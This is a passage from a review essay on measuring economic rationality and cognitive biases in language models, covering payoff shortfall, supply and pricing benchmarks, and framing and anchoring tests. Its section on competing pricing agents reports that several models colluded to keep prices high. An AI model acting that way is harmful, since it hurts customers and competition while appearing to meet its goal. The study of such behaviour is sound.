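In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied the condition to a language model's choices, and none seems to have appeared since. A researcher could easily run such an experiment by assigning the model one role, describing the possible states, and asking it to divide a budget at many different prices. Asking for the model's probabilities in separate sessions would connect this test to the others. For example, if the model had put the chance of rain at 30%, buying 11 expensive rain tickets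 and 8 cheap dry ones would contradict that estimate under any concave utility function that values money equally in both kinds of weather.

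## Doing well by a goal the model was given

When people delegate an economic task to a model, they often state a goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing cost. A researcher can then judge even a single choice by how well it serves that goal, which tests of consistency cannot do.

### The payoff shortfall

The usual measure is the gap between the best expected payoff available and the expected payoff of what the model chose:

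shortfall(a) = max over a′ of E[U(a′) | I] − E[U(a) | I]

Here a is the model's choice, a′ ranges over all the options, U is the payoff under the stated goal, and I is the information the model had. The shortfall is zero for the best choice and positive for any worse one.

Suppose a shop asks a model to order goods that will sell for $1,000 if they arrive by Friday and will be worthless if they don't. The shop pays the supplier either way and wants the highest expected profit.

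| Supplier | Price | Chance of arriving by Friday | Expected profit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 60% | $300 | $150 |
| B | $450 | 90% | $450 | $0 |
| C | $600 | 99% | $390 | $60 |

The right answer is B. Consistency tests have no right answer of this kind because the agent may have any goal. The verdict depends on the researcher stating the goal fully. If one missed delivery would bankrupt the shop, C might be the better choice, and the payoff function should include the cost of bankruptcy.

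### Bad decisions and bad luck

If the model orders from A and the goods arrive on time, the shop makes $700, more than it can make by ordering from B. This happens 60% of the time, but A is still the wrong choice. A researcher can avoid rewarding luck by scoring expected profit instead of actual profit, or by averaging actual profit over many runs.

Comparing the model with someone who has better information causes a different error. A buyer who knew in advance which suppliers would deliver would order from the cheapest of them, or order nothing if all three would be late. If the deliveries are independent, this buyer would earn about $634 on average. A model that always chose B would fall $184 short of that without making any mistake.

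### Rational value risk

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* extends the shortfall to any task whose answers can be scored. Its measure, rational value risk, is the expected utility of a rational strategy's answers minus that of the model's answers, averaged over many questions. The paper defines the rational strategy as the one a model would follow if its parameters had the best possible values. Nobody can compute that strategy, so the researchers used substitutes.

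For mathematics and programming, they gave a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and assumed that a rational strategy always scores 1, so rational value risk equals the error rate. On recent competition problems from the MathArena benchmark, it was 0.431 for GPT-5.5, 0.510 for GPT-5.2 and 0.885 for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model. The margins of error for the two GPT models were about ±0.1, so it is uncertain which of them did better.

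For open-ended conversation, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, served as a proxy for the rational strategy. A judge model compared each answer with one that people had preferred, and awarded 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.713 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.504, a gap of about 0.21. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers itself, the gap shrank to 0.034, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

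The researchers conclude that models reason less rationally as tasks get harder. This uses "rationally" too broadly, because a model that fails a competition problem may simply be unable to solve it. Their majority-voting results are more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question in a standard mathematics test several times and submitted its most common answer, its error rate fell from 0.451 with two attempts to 0.212 with 32. Its parameters had not changed, so it could already solve many of the problems it often got wrong in a single attempt.

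*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this difference between having an ability and using it. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and it infers those capabilities from the model's performance on separate subtasks. Most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. In the supplier example, a researcher could ask the model only to calculate the three expected profits. If the model got them right 98% of the time but chose B in only 70% of full tasks, poor arithmetic would explain little of the shortfall.

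### Answering a different question

A model may also calculate correctly but solve the wrong problem. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) found many such errors with STEER-ME, a benchmark of microeconomic reasoning. They divided this reasoning into 58 skills, such as deriving demand and maximising profit, all for settings where no individual can influence prices. (An earlier benchmark, STEER, covered strategic decisions.) They wrote templates for multiple-choice questions by hand and had GPT-4o adapt them to up to ten subjects, including medicine and sport.

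They tested 27 models, from Llama 2 7B to o1-preview, all now replaced by newer ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate on the 13 skills they tested it on. No other model did consistently better than the rest.

When asked to find the cheapest way of reaching a given level of utility, GPT-4o instead solved the more familiar problem of getting the most utility from a given budget in 51% of its wrong answers. When asked to spread consumption over time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year in 36% of its wrong answers. Raman and colleagues warn that these near misses can look correct to a user who cannot check them.

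The answer options also helped the models. One question described a wallet maker's production function, the cost of adding capital, and three possible prices for the next day with their probabilities, then asked how much capital to add. GPT-4o calculated the profit for each of the four options and picked the highest. Raman and colleagues regard this as a shortcut that avoids the economic reasoning they wanted to test. It is a good way to get the highest payoff from four options, but a real manager doesn't get a list that includes the best answer. When the researchers hid the options until GPT-4o had finished its reasoning, its accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When they asked for an answer in free text, no model exceeded 10%, though they did not test o1-preview this way.

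### Learning an unfamiliar market

Textbook questions supply every number the model needs, whereas a business has to discover how its customers and suppliers behave. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of discovery with three simulated jobs, each lasting up to 100 rounds. The agents took one action per round, saw the result, and could leave themselves notes for later rounds.

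- Procurement: buy the combination of products that supports the most workers within a budget, without knowing how effective each product is.
- Scheduling: assign workers to tasks so that no worker and task would both prefer each other to their current match. The agent does not know the preferences but sees some of the mismatches after each attempt.
- Pricing: set prices to maximise profit while demand shifts in a predictable pattern that the agent has to work out.

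The hardest versions had 100 products to buy, 50 workers to assign and 10 products to price. Each model attempted 12 random instances of each. Scores for procurement and pricing are percentages of the best possible result. In scheduling, a score of 100 means no mismatches and 0 means as many mismatches as a random assignment would produce.

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
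| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and scores rose quickly over that period. But only two of the eight models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did better at scheduling than a very simple program that repeatedly picks one reported mismatch at random and fixes it. The program scored 76.0.

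Performance improved least in pricing. In the version with a single product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated changes in demand in 10 of 12 instances, while GPT-5 adapted far less well. A low pricing score partly reflects the agent's limited information, because the best possible profit assumes knowledge of demand that the agent could only estimate. The procurement score is fairer in this respect because it counts only the best of the 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found the optimal purchase in 8 of the 12 hardest instances.

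Procurement also lets researchers roughly separate calculation from learning. The agent knows the prices and its budget, so it can fill the budget without exceeding it by calculation alone, but it has to experiment to find out which products work best. The four reasoning models that Fish and colleagues tested used their budgets better than the four other models and also scored higher.

### Knowing what is wrong and acting on it

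*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests a model against a benchmark that uses only the information the model has. The model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Its costs depend partly on six conditions it cannot observe directly, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier. It reads noisy weekly reports, writes down its assessment of these conditions and places an order. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

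The reference policy updates its probabilities for the six conditions by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action on a short list. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that always orders up to the same stock level and ignores the warning signs. The score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

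Each model played 50 scenarios, once each. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude scored 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Scenarios where it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
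| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two did worse on average than a rule that does not try to detect them. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 identified congestion at the port, then stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the model ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week.

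Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfalls to action rather than belief. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The reference policy uses the exact probability that each problem will start or persist, while the models received only a description in words. A model can correctly identify port congestion and still misjudge how long it will last, which is an error of belief. Luck also affects the size of the shortfalls, because the reference policy does well on average but not in every scenario. The models beat it in 33 of the 196 runs with a valid score.

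Another of their measures is how often the models ran out of stock in weeks when they had correctly named a problem, which was 34–43% of the time in scenarios with long disruptions. Across all scenarios, the models ran out more often in those weeks than in weeks when they had missed the problem. Severe problems are easier to notice but also make it harder to avoid running out, so a shortage doesn't prove that the model failed to act.

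A simpler experiment shows the gap between knowledge and action more directly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses in which to collect as much reward as possible. A good player tries unfamiliar buttons early on, because one may be better than the current favourite. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still pressed the button with the best record so far. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 6.5 on average. Further training on the rewards made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices. These are fairly small models from 2024, but a model that passes a written economics test could fail in the same way when it has to act.

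### Trade-offs that the user left open

A payoff shortfall exists only if the goal specifies how to weigh one outcome against another. Goals often leave this out. For example, a user may ask for a good portfolio without saying how much risk she will accept, so the model uses its default attitude to risk. For such cases, Fish and colleagues use what they call litmus tests, which record how a model makes a trade-off without marking it right or wrong.

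In one of these tests, the model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 rounds. It is told to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in pay, but not how much each goal matters. Equal pay would reduce revenue by about 30%. The test places the outcome on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (efficiency). In separate runs, the model pursues only one of the two goals, and these runs have a right answer, unlike those with both goals.

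Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 out of 1 for competence when pursuing a single goal. When it had to balance two goals, every run fell either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on the scale, so it did not combine them consistently. Most of the other models were more consistent.

In another test, models choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. For a delay of one year, GPT-5's choices implied an interest rate of 4.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied 12.0%. Neither rate is a mistake unless the user has specified a different one. When given a rate, nearly all the models followed it accurately.

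### Payoffs that depend on other players

In a strategic situation, the best choice may depend on what others do, but a test can still count playing a dominated strategy as an error. A strategy is dominated if another one does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. An agent therefore never loses by playing the better strategy instead.

Suppose many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so any higher guess is dominated. If everyone knows this and expects the others to know it, nobody should guess above 44.4, and repeating the argument leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. But if real players average 36, the winning number is 24, and a test that rewarded answers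 close to 0 would penalise the model that predicted its opponents best.

Equilibrium play is easier to defend in games where one player's gain is another's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees breaking even on average. But it gives up potential winnings. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A fairer test would fix the opponents, tell the model what it could reasonably know about them, and measure how far its payoff falls below that of the best response.

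Repeating a game can also change which choice is best. Suppose two shops earn $10 a day each if both charge a high price and $6 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $12 and the other earns $2. On a single day, the low price earns more whatever the other shop charges. But if a shop's rival starts high and then copies the shop's price from the day before, the shop earns $100 over ten days by always charging the high price and $66 by always charging the low one. The one-day game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fish and colleagues point out that some benchmarks count cooperation in such games as success, while others reward the self-interested choice.

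They therefore treat pricing between competitors as another litmus test. Pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds, each told to maximise its own profit. A score of 0 means prices settled at the one-round equilibrium or below, and 1 means they reached the level that maximises the sellers' combined profit. The seven models tested colluded to different degrees. An agent that sustains high prices does well by the goal in its instructions, but customers and competition authorities would object to its behaviour.

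## Low susceptibility to cognitive biases

A payoff shortfall measures how much worse a choice was than the best one available, but not what caused the mistake. Psychologists test for a suspected cause, such as a number mentioned in passing or a change of wording, by varying it while keeping everything else the same and comparing the answers. A model has low susceptibility to a bias if its answers change little in such a test.

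### Measuring a bias as a difference

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote templates for testing 30 biases and had GPT-4o adapt them to 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager who must allocate a budget to promote a new service. The control prompt asks what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A program generated that number, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

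Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took items from this benchmark and scored them with a simple effect size:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If the control answers average option 5 out of 11 and the treatment answers average option 7, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

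For estimates without fixed options, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a logarithmic index:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

A model that estimates 90 after an anchor of 50, and 110 after an anchor of 200, has an index of 0.14. An index of 1 would mean the estimate rose by the same proportion as the anchor. The paper calculates the index separately for irrelevant anchors and for anchors presented as informative, since a sensible forecaster may respond to informative ones.

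A simpler test is to ask a single question and score the answer against a key. For example, the question might be which is more likely next week, a storm or a storm that causes a flood. A model that picks the second option may have a bias, but it may also have misread the question or have a habit of answering "B". Comparing matched conditions cancels out any habit that affects both equally, but it can't detect an error that is the same in both, so a manager who always allocates 100% has a bias score of zero.

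Accuracy on single questions can also hide sensitivity to wording. If a model answers every question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, its accuracy is 50%, but it gets no question right in both. *FramingQA* (2026) found that open models of up to 70 billion parameters could have moderate average accuracy on questions about law, medicine and finance, but almost no consistency across wordings.

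Even matched prompts may differ in more than the intended detail. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring treatment, for example, adds a whole question as well as a number. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing how an earlier user message affects a model, by comparing no earlier message, a neutral one and a biased one. If a model's bias scores in these conditions were 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25, then 0.08 of the 0.15 increase with the biased message would come from having any message at all. The paper's formula compares the absolute values of scores, so a message that turned a score of −0.2 into 0.2 would appear to have no effect.

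### Noise that looks like bias

In the best-known framing problem, which *CogBias* (2026) uses as its example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second version describes the same certain outcome as 400 deaths. People tend to choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

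Suppose a researcher puts both versions to two models, with these invented results:

| | Picks the certain programme, "200 saved" | Picks the certain programme, "400 die" | Answers differ between wordings | Answers differ between repeats of one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | 56% | 40% |

Model 1 has no framing effect. But if the researcher asked for only one answer to each version, the two answers would differ 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), which could easily be mistaken for a large bias. Repeating the same wording would show that the wording isn't the cause, because those answers differ just as often. Model 2 has a framing effect, and its answers differ 16 percentage points more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. With two options, this excess is always the square of the difference in choice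 rates (here 0.4²), so the difference in rates is easier to interpret.

Noise can resemble bias, depending on how scores are averaged. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models and, as a baseline, a program that answered at random. The program's average score was close to zero on every bias because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. But when they averaged the absolute values of the scores, the program got 0.54, higher than any of the models, which got between 0.32 and 0.41.

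Some framing effects are far too large to be noise. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of the prompt raised the share of answers choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. Other effects disappear when measured against a baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared each type of framing with a paraphrase that kept the original framing. Value-laden narration changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, but more vivid narration changed them no more often than the paraphrase did.

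*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of cases. Interpreting this result also requires a baseline, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between a biased answer and an unbiased one would give the biased one 50% of the time.

### Beliefs and preferences

Biases of belief break a rule of probability. They include:

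- Base-rate neglect: ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case.
- The conjunction fallacy: rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.
- The gambler's fallacy: expecting tails to be more likely after a run of heads.

Some cognitive biases are errors whatever the agent wants. The standard for judging biases of preference is more disputed. These include loss aversion, framing effects and the endowment effect, which is asking more to give up an object than one would pay to get it. Some economists don't consider loss aversion irrational, and it is debatable whether even framing effects are errors when a model gives advice. A user who writes about a "40% chance of failure" may be hinting that she is worried about failing, and a good adviser might respond to that.

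One test of base-rate neglect comes from a 1973 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The researcher tells the model that a group has 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, describes one member's personality and hobbies, and asks how likely he is to be an engineer. In a separate session, the researcher gives the same description but changes the group to 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is an engineer should rise by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, however informative the description is. A model that answers 40% in the first session should answer about 78% in the second. If it answers 40% both times, it has ignored the base rate.

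Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, use another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems to test preferences. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the certain option leaves it with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain gain in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

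Bini and colleagues classify this pattern as human-like. They count an answer as rational only if the model takes the certain option both times, which is stricter than expected utility theory requires. An agent that enjoys risk could gamble both times and still maximize its expected utility, and a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent.

### Early results

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic problems from psychology. According to Kraishan's summary, they found several human-like errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found that training models to follow instructions could introduce biases that the original models lacked.

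Malberg and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. For most biases, the average score was in the same direction as people's. The clearest exceptions were the status quo bias and the disposition effect (holding on to losing investments while selling winners), where the models favoured change more than people do. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

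### Rational beliefs and human-like preferences

Bini and colleagues separated biases in preferences from biases in beliefs and found that the two moved in opposite directions as models improved. Their study, first circulated in January 2025 and revised a year later, uses sixteen questions from psychology. The six preference questions cover loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity, the weighting of probabilities, narrow framing (considering each gamble in isolation), aversion to unknown odds, and impatience about the near future. The ten belief questions cover the three fallacies listed above, small samples, confirmation bias, anchoring, and overconfidence.

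The researchers asked each model every question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like or other. Where a question compared two scenarios, they put both in the same prompt and told the model to treat them separately. For each of the four main models, the table shows how many questions got each type of answer reliably more than half the time.

| Model | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
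|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Bini and colleagues also tested an older model and a smaller one from each family. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions rationally, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the four families, the main models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to do so for a preference question. Compared with the smaller models, they were 24 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally and 33 points less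 likely to do so for a preference question.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answer. They did not test either explanation.

The belief result is more secure than the preference result, which is based on only six questions. One of those questions tests aversion to unknown odds, which all four main models showed in every run but which isn't clearly a mistake. The comparison by size is also imperfect, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it is newer and scored higher on the MMLU exam.

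They also ran two economic experiments on the six models that could handle charts. In the first, which Afrouzi and colleagues designed for people, the model sees a chart of 40 past values and predicts the next ones. Each value equals a fraction ρ of the previous one, plus random noise, so the best forecast for the next period is ρ times the latest value. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who predicts 30 is acting as if ρ were 0.6.

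People overestimate ρ, especially when it is low, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The next-period forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied values close to the true ρ, but these larger models overestimated it when forecasting five periods ahead. When the prompt explained what kind of process had produced the series, they overestimated ρ even for the next period, though the same explanation makes no difference to people.

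The other experiment follows Bose and colleagues, who found that people invest more in a share when its price chart draws attention to its good days. Models saw charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. Bini and colleagues report that larger models responded to this visual salience in a more human-like way, but in some cases this only means that they departed less from the human pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash invested less in shares whose charts drew attention to good days (a coefficient of −0.030), and the estimate for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro is closer to the human result but still negative (about −0.008).

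### Whether the pattern holds for reasoning models

Newer models have replaced all twelve that Bini and colleagues tested. Studies of current reasoning models use different questions, and their results conflict.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 closely matched those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles that tend to lead people away from maximising expected payoff. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two groups of models.

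On this evidence, the preferences of reasoning models have become less human-like, contrary to the trend that Bini and colleagues found. But a cautious model could choose an option with a lower expected payoff without being biased.

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their measure has a similar limitation:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

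P(gain) and P(loss) are the probabilities of choosing a given gamble when it is presented as gains or as losses. A model scores 1 if its choice reverses completely between the two presentations. This reversal is correct for an agent that maximises expected payoff, because the gamble with the larger average gain has the larger average loss when its gains become losses. But an agent that always took the safer option would score 0, even though its choices could fit expected utility theory. The typical human pattern, cautious with gains and bold with losses, would score well. This may be why people appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

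Kraishan found no benefit from reasoning. He tested six biases, with five vignettes for each, on GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The average size of the bias score was 0.03 higher for reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he raised the limit on Claude's reasoning, its average use rose from 0 to 620 reasoning tokens, but its bias scores didn't shrink. The study can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

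Of the six biases, Kraishan found only anchoring in the same direction as in people, with an average score of 0.16. The average was −0.34 for framing and −0.59 for loss aversion, though results varied widely across the five loss aversion vignettes. Malberg and colleagues had found positive averages in older models, 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion. Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed models past neutrality, so they now err in the opposite direction to people.

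Another possible explanation is that Kraishan's scores have the wrong sign. The formula that Malberg and colleagues use for most tests subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer before multiplying by k. Kraishan states that he applied the benchmark's k as specified, but his formula subtracts in the opposite order. Unless he also adjusted k, human-like biases would appear as negative scores. Anchoring could be an exception, because the benchmark's full formula can measure distance from a reference value. If the signs are wrong, the framing and loss aversion results would be human-like and would support Bini and colleagues' pattern. The sign does not affect the finding that reasoning did not reduce the size of the biases.

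In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that current models are sensitive to framing. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights, in which the model advises whether to take a risky step. The prompt gives either the chance of a good outcome (say, 60%) or the chance of not getting it (40%). The model can answer yes, no or uncertain.

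The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases across seven models. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 0.6% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse. In the most common change, the model was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and answered no when it gave the chance of failure. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording and in 34.3% of comparisons between different wordings, so noise accounts for only a small part of the effect.

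These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues if reasoning mainly helps when there is something to calculate. A model can work out the expected payoff of a gamble, but no calculation shows whether a 60% chance of success justifies an operation. Many of the belief questions answered correctly by the larger models tested by Bini and colleagues also have calculable answers. For current models, the distinction between calculation and judgment may therefore matter more than the one between beliefs and preferences, though no study has tested this directly.

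### Instructions that reduce bias

Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the evidence for the second effect is weak. Telling the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions.

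Longer instructions did not work better than the rational-investor sentence alone. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to that sentence and found no significant improvement. They also tried adding a summary of the human biases that Kahneman and Tversky described, with an instruction to avoid them. Compared with the sentence alone, this lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20. They attribute this to information overload, but the summary may also have prompted the models to imitate the behaviour it described.

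Changing how the prompt presents the facts can work better than giving the model instructions. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of answers that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the disagreement between repeats of the same prompt. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the share only to 22.8%.

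To reduce anchoring, Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The bias fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that asking a model for several estimates instead of one doesn't reliably reduce bias either.

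### Defining a bias and recognising one

A model's ability to explain a bias is poor evidence that it can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to identify examples, write new ones, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

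The potemkin rate, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, is the failure rate on these tasks. It was 0.40 for both writing examples and editing. For identifying examples it was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so about 28% of those answers were wrong. These averages cover all three subjects, not just biases.

For the psychological concepts, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them. One item in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online record of the benchmark, is about the IKEA effect, the tendency to overvalue things one has made oneself. In the post, a woman complains that her husband won't try a cake she baked. The model has to add a line of dialogue showing that the effect is absent. GPT-4o had her tell her husband that he doesn't value the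 things she spends time on, but the IKEA effect is about how she values her own work.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what they had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than GPT-4o at writing examples and worse at editing, so a model can apply a concept consistently but incorrectly.

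These tests measure whether a model recognises a bias in someone else's behaviour, which is different from avoiding it in its own answers. A model could fail to spot anchoring in a Reddit post and still ignore an irrelevant number when setting a budget.

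## Whether a score belongs to the model or to the test

To give a language model a CCEI or an anchoring score, a researcher must write a prompt, choose the settings and decide how to read the answers. Any of these decisions can change the score, so it may reflect the test as much as the model.

The score could describe the model's weights, which are set in training and stay the same in every conversation. It could describe a configuration, meaning those weights plus a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), a temperature and an answer format. Or it could describe a role the model is told to play. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, for example, tests base-rate neglect by telling the model to act like a survey participant. The prompt describes a man who lives in a fancy neighbourhood and belongs to a group of 995 nurses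 and 5 doctors. A model that calls him a doctor may be neglecting the base rate, or it may be correctly imitating a participant who would neglect it.

One experiment measures a model under one combination of prompt, settings and role. That is enough for a company that wants to know how its own shopping agent will behave. A claim about the model itself, such as "GPT-4o is economically rational", is justified only if the score stays roughly the same when the researcher varies all three.

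### Whether different roles should agree

The axioms describe a single decision-maker. If Ann buys tea when coffee is cheaper, and Bob buys coffee when tea is cheaper, neither is irrational, but their combined purchases could violate GARP. Andrews therefore recommends testing one role at a time. He considers it unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles at all.

One argument against requiring a model's answers to agree across roles is that each role can have its own aims and knowledge. A model playing a farmer and then a meteorologist should perhaps give different chances of rain, because the two would know different things. On this view, the model wouldn't be contradicting itself, just as a novelist isn't when her characters disagree.

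But sometimes the same person bears the consequences of both roles. Suppose a firm uses one model both to buy software licences and to sell those it no longer needs. If the buying agent pays $120 for a licence and the selling agent sells an identical one for $90, the firm loses $30, even if each agent is consistent on its own. It also seems reasonable to expect the same answer across roles when a role adds no relevant information. If the farmer and the meteorologist receive the same data and the prompt asks for the model's own estimate, two different answers are hard to justify. The researcher therefore has to decide who the decision-maker is before pooling answers.

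### Random slips and real cycles

Suppose an agent always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but names the wrong option in 10% of its answers. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers have a 9% chance of forming a cycle. This happens if the agent slips only on A against C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081), or if it slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009).

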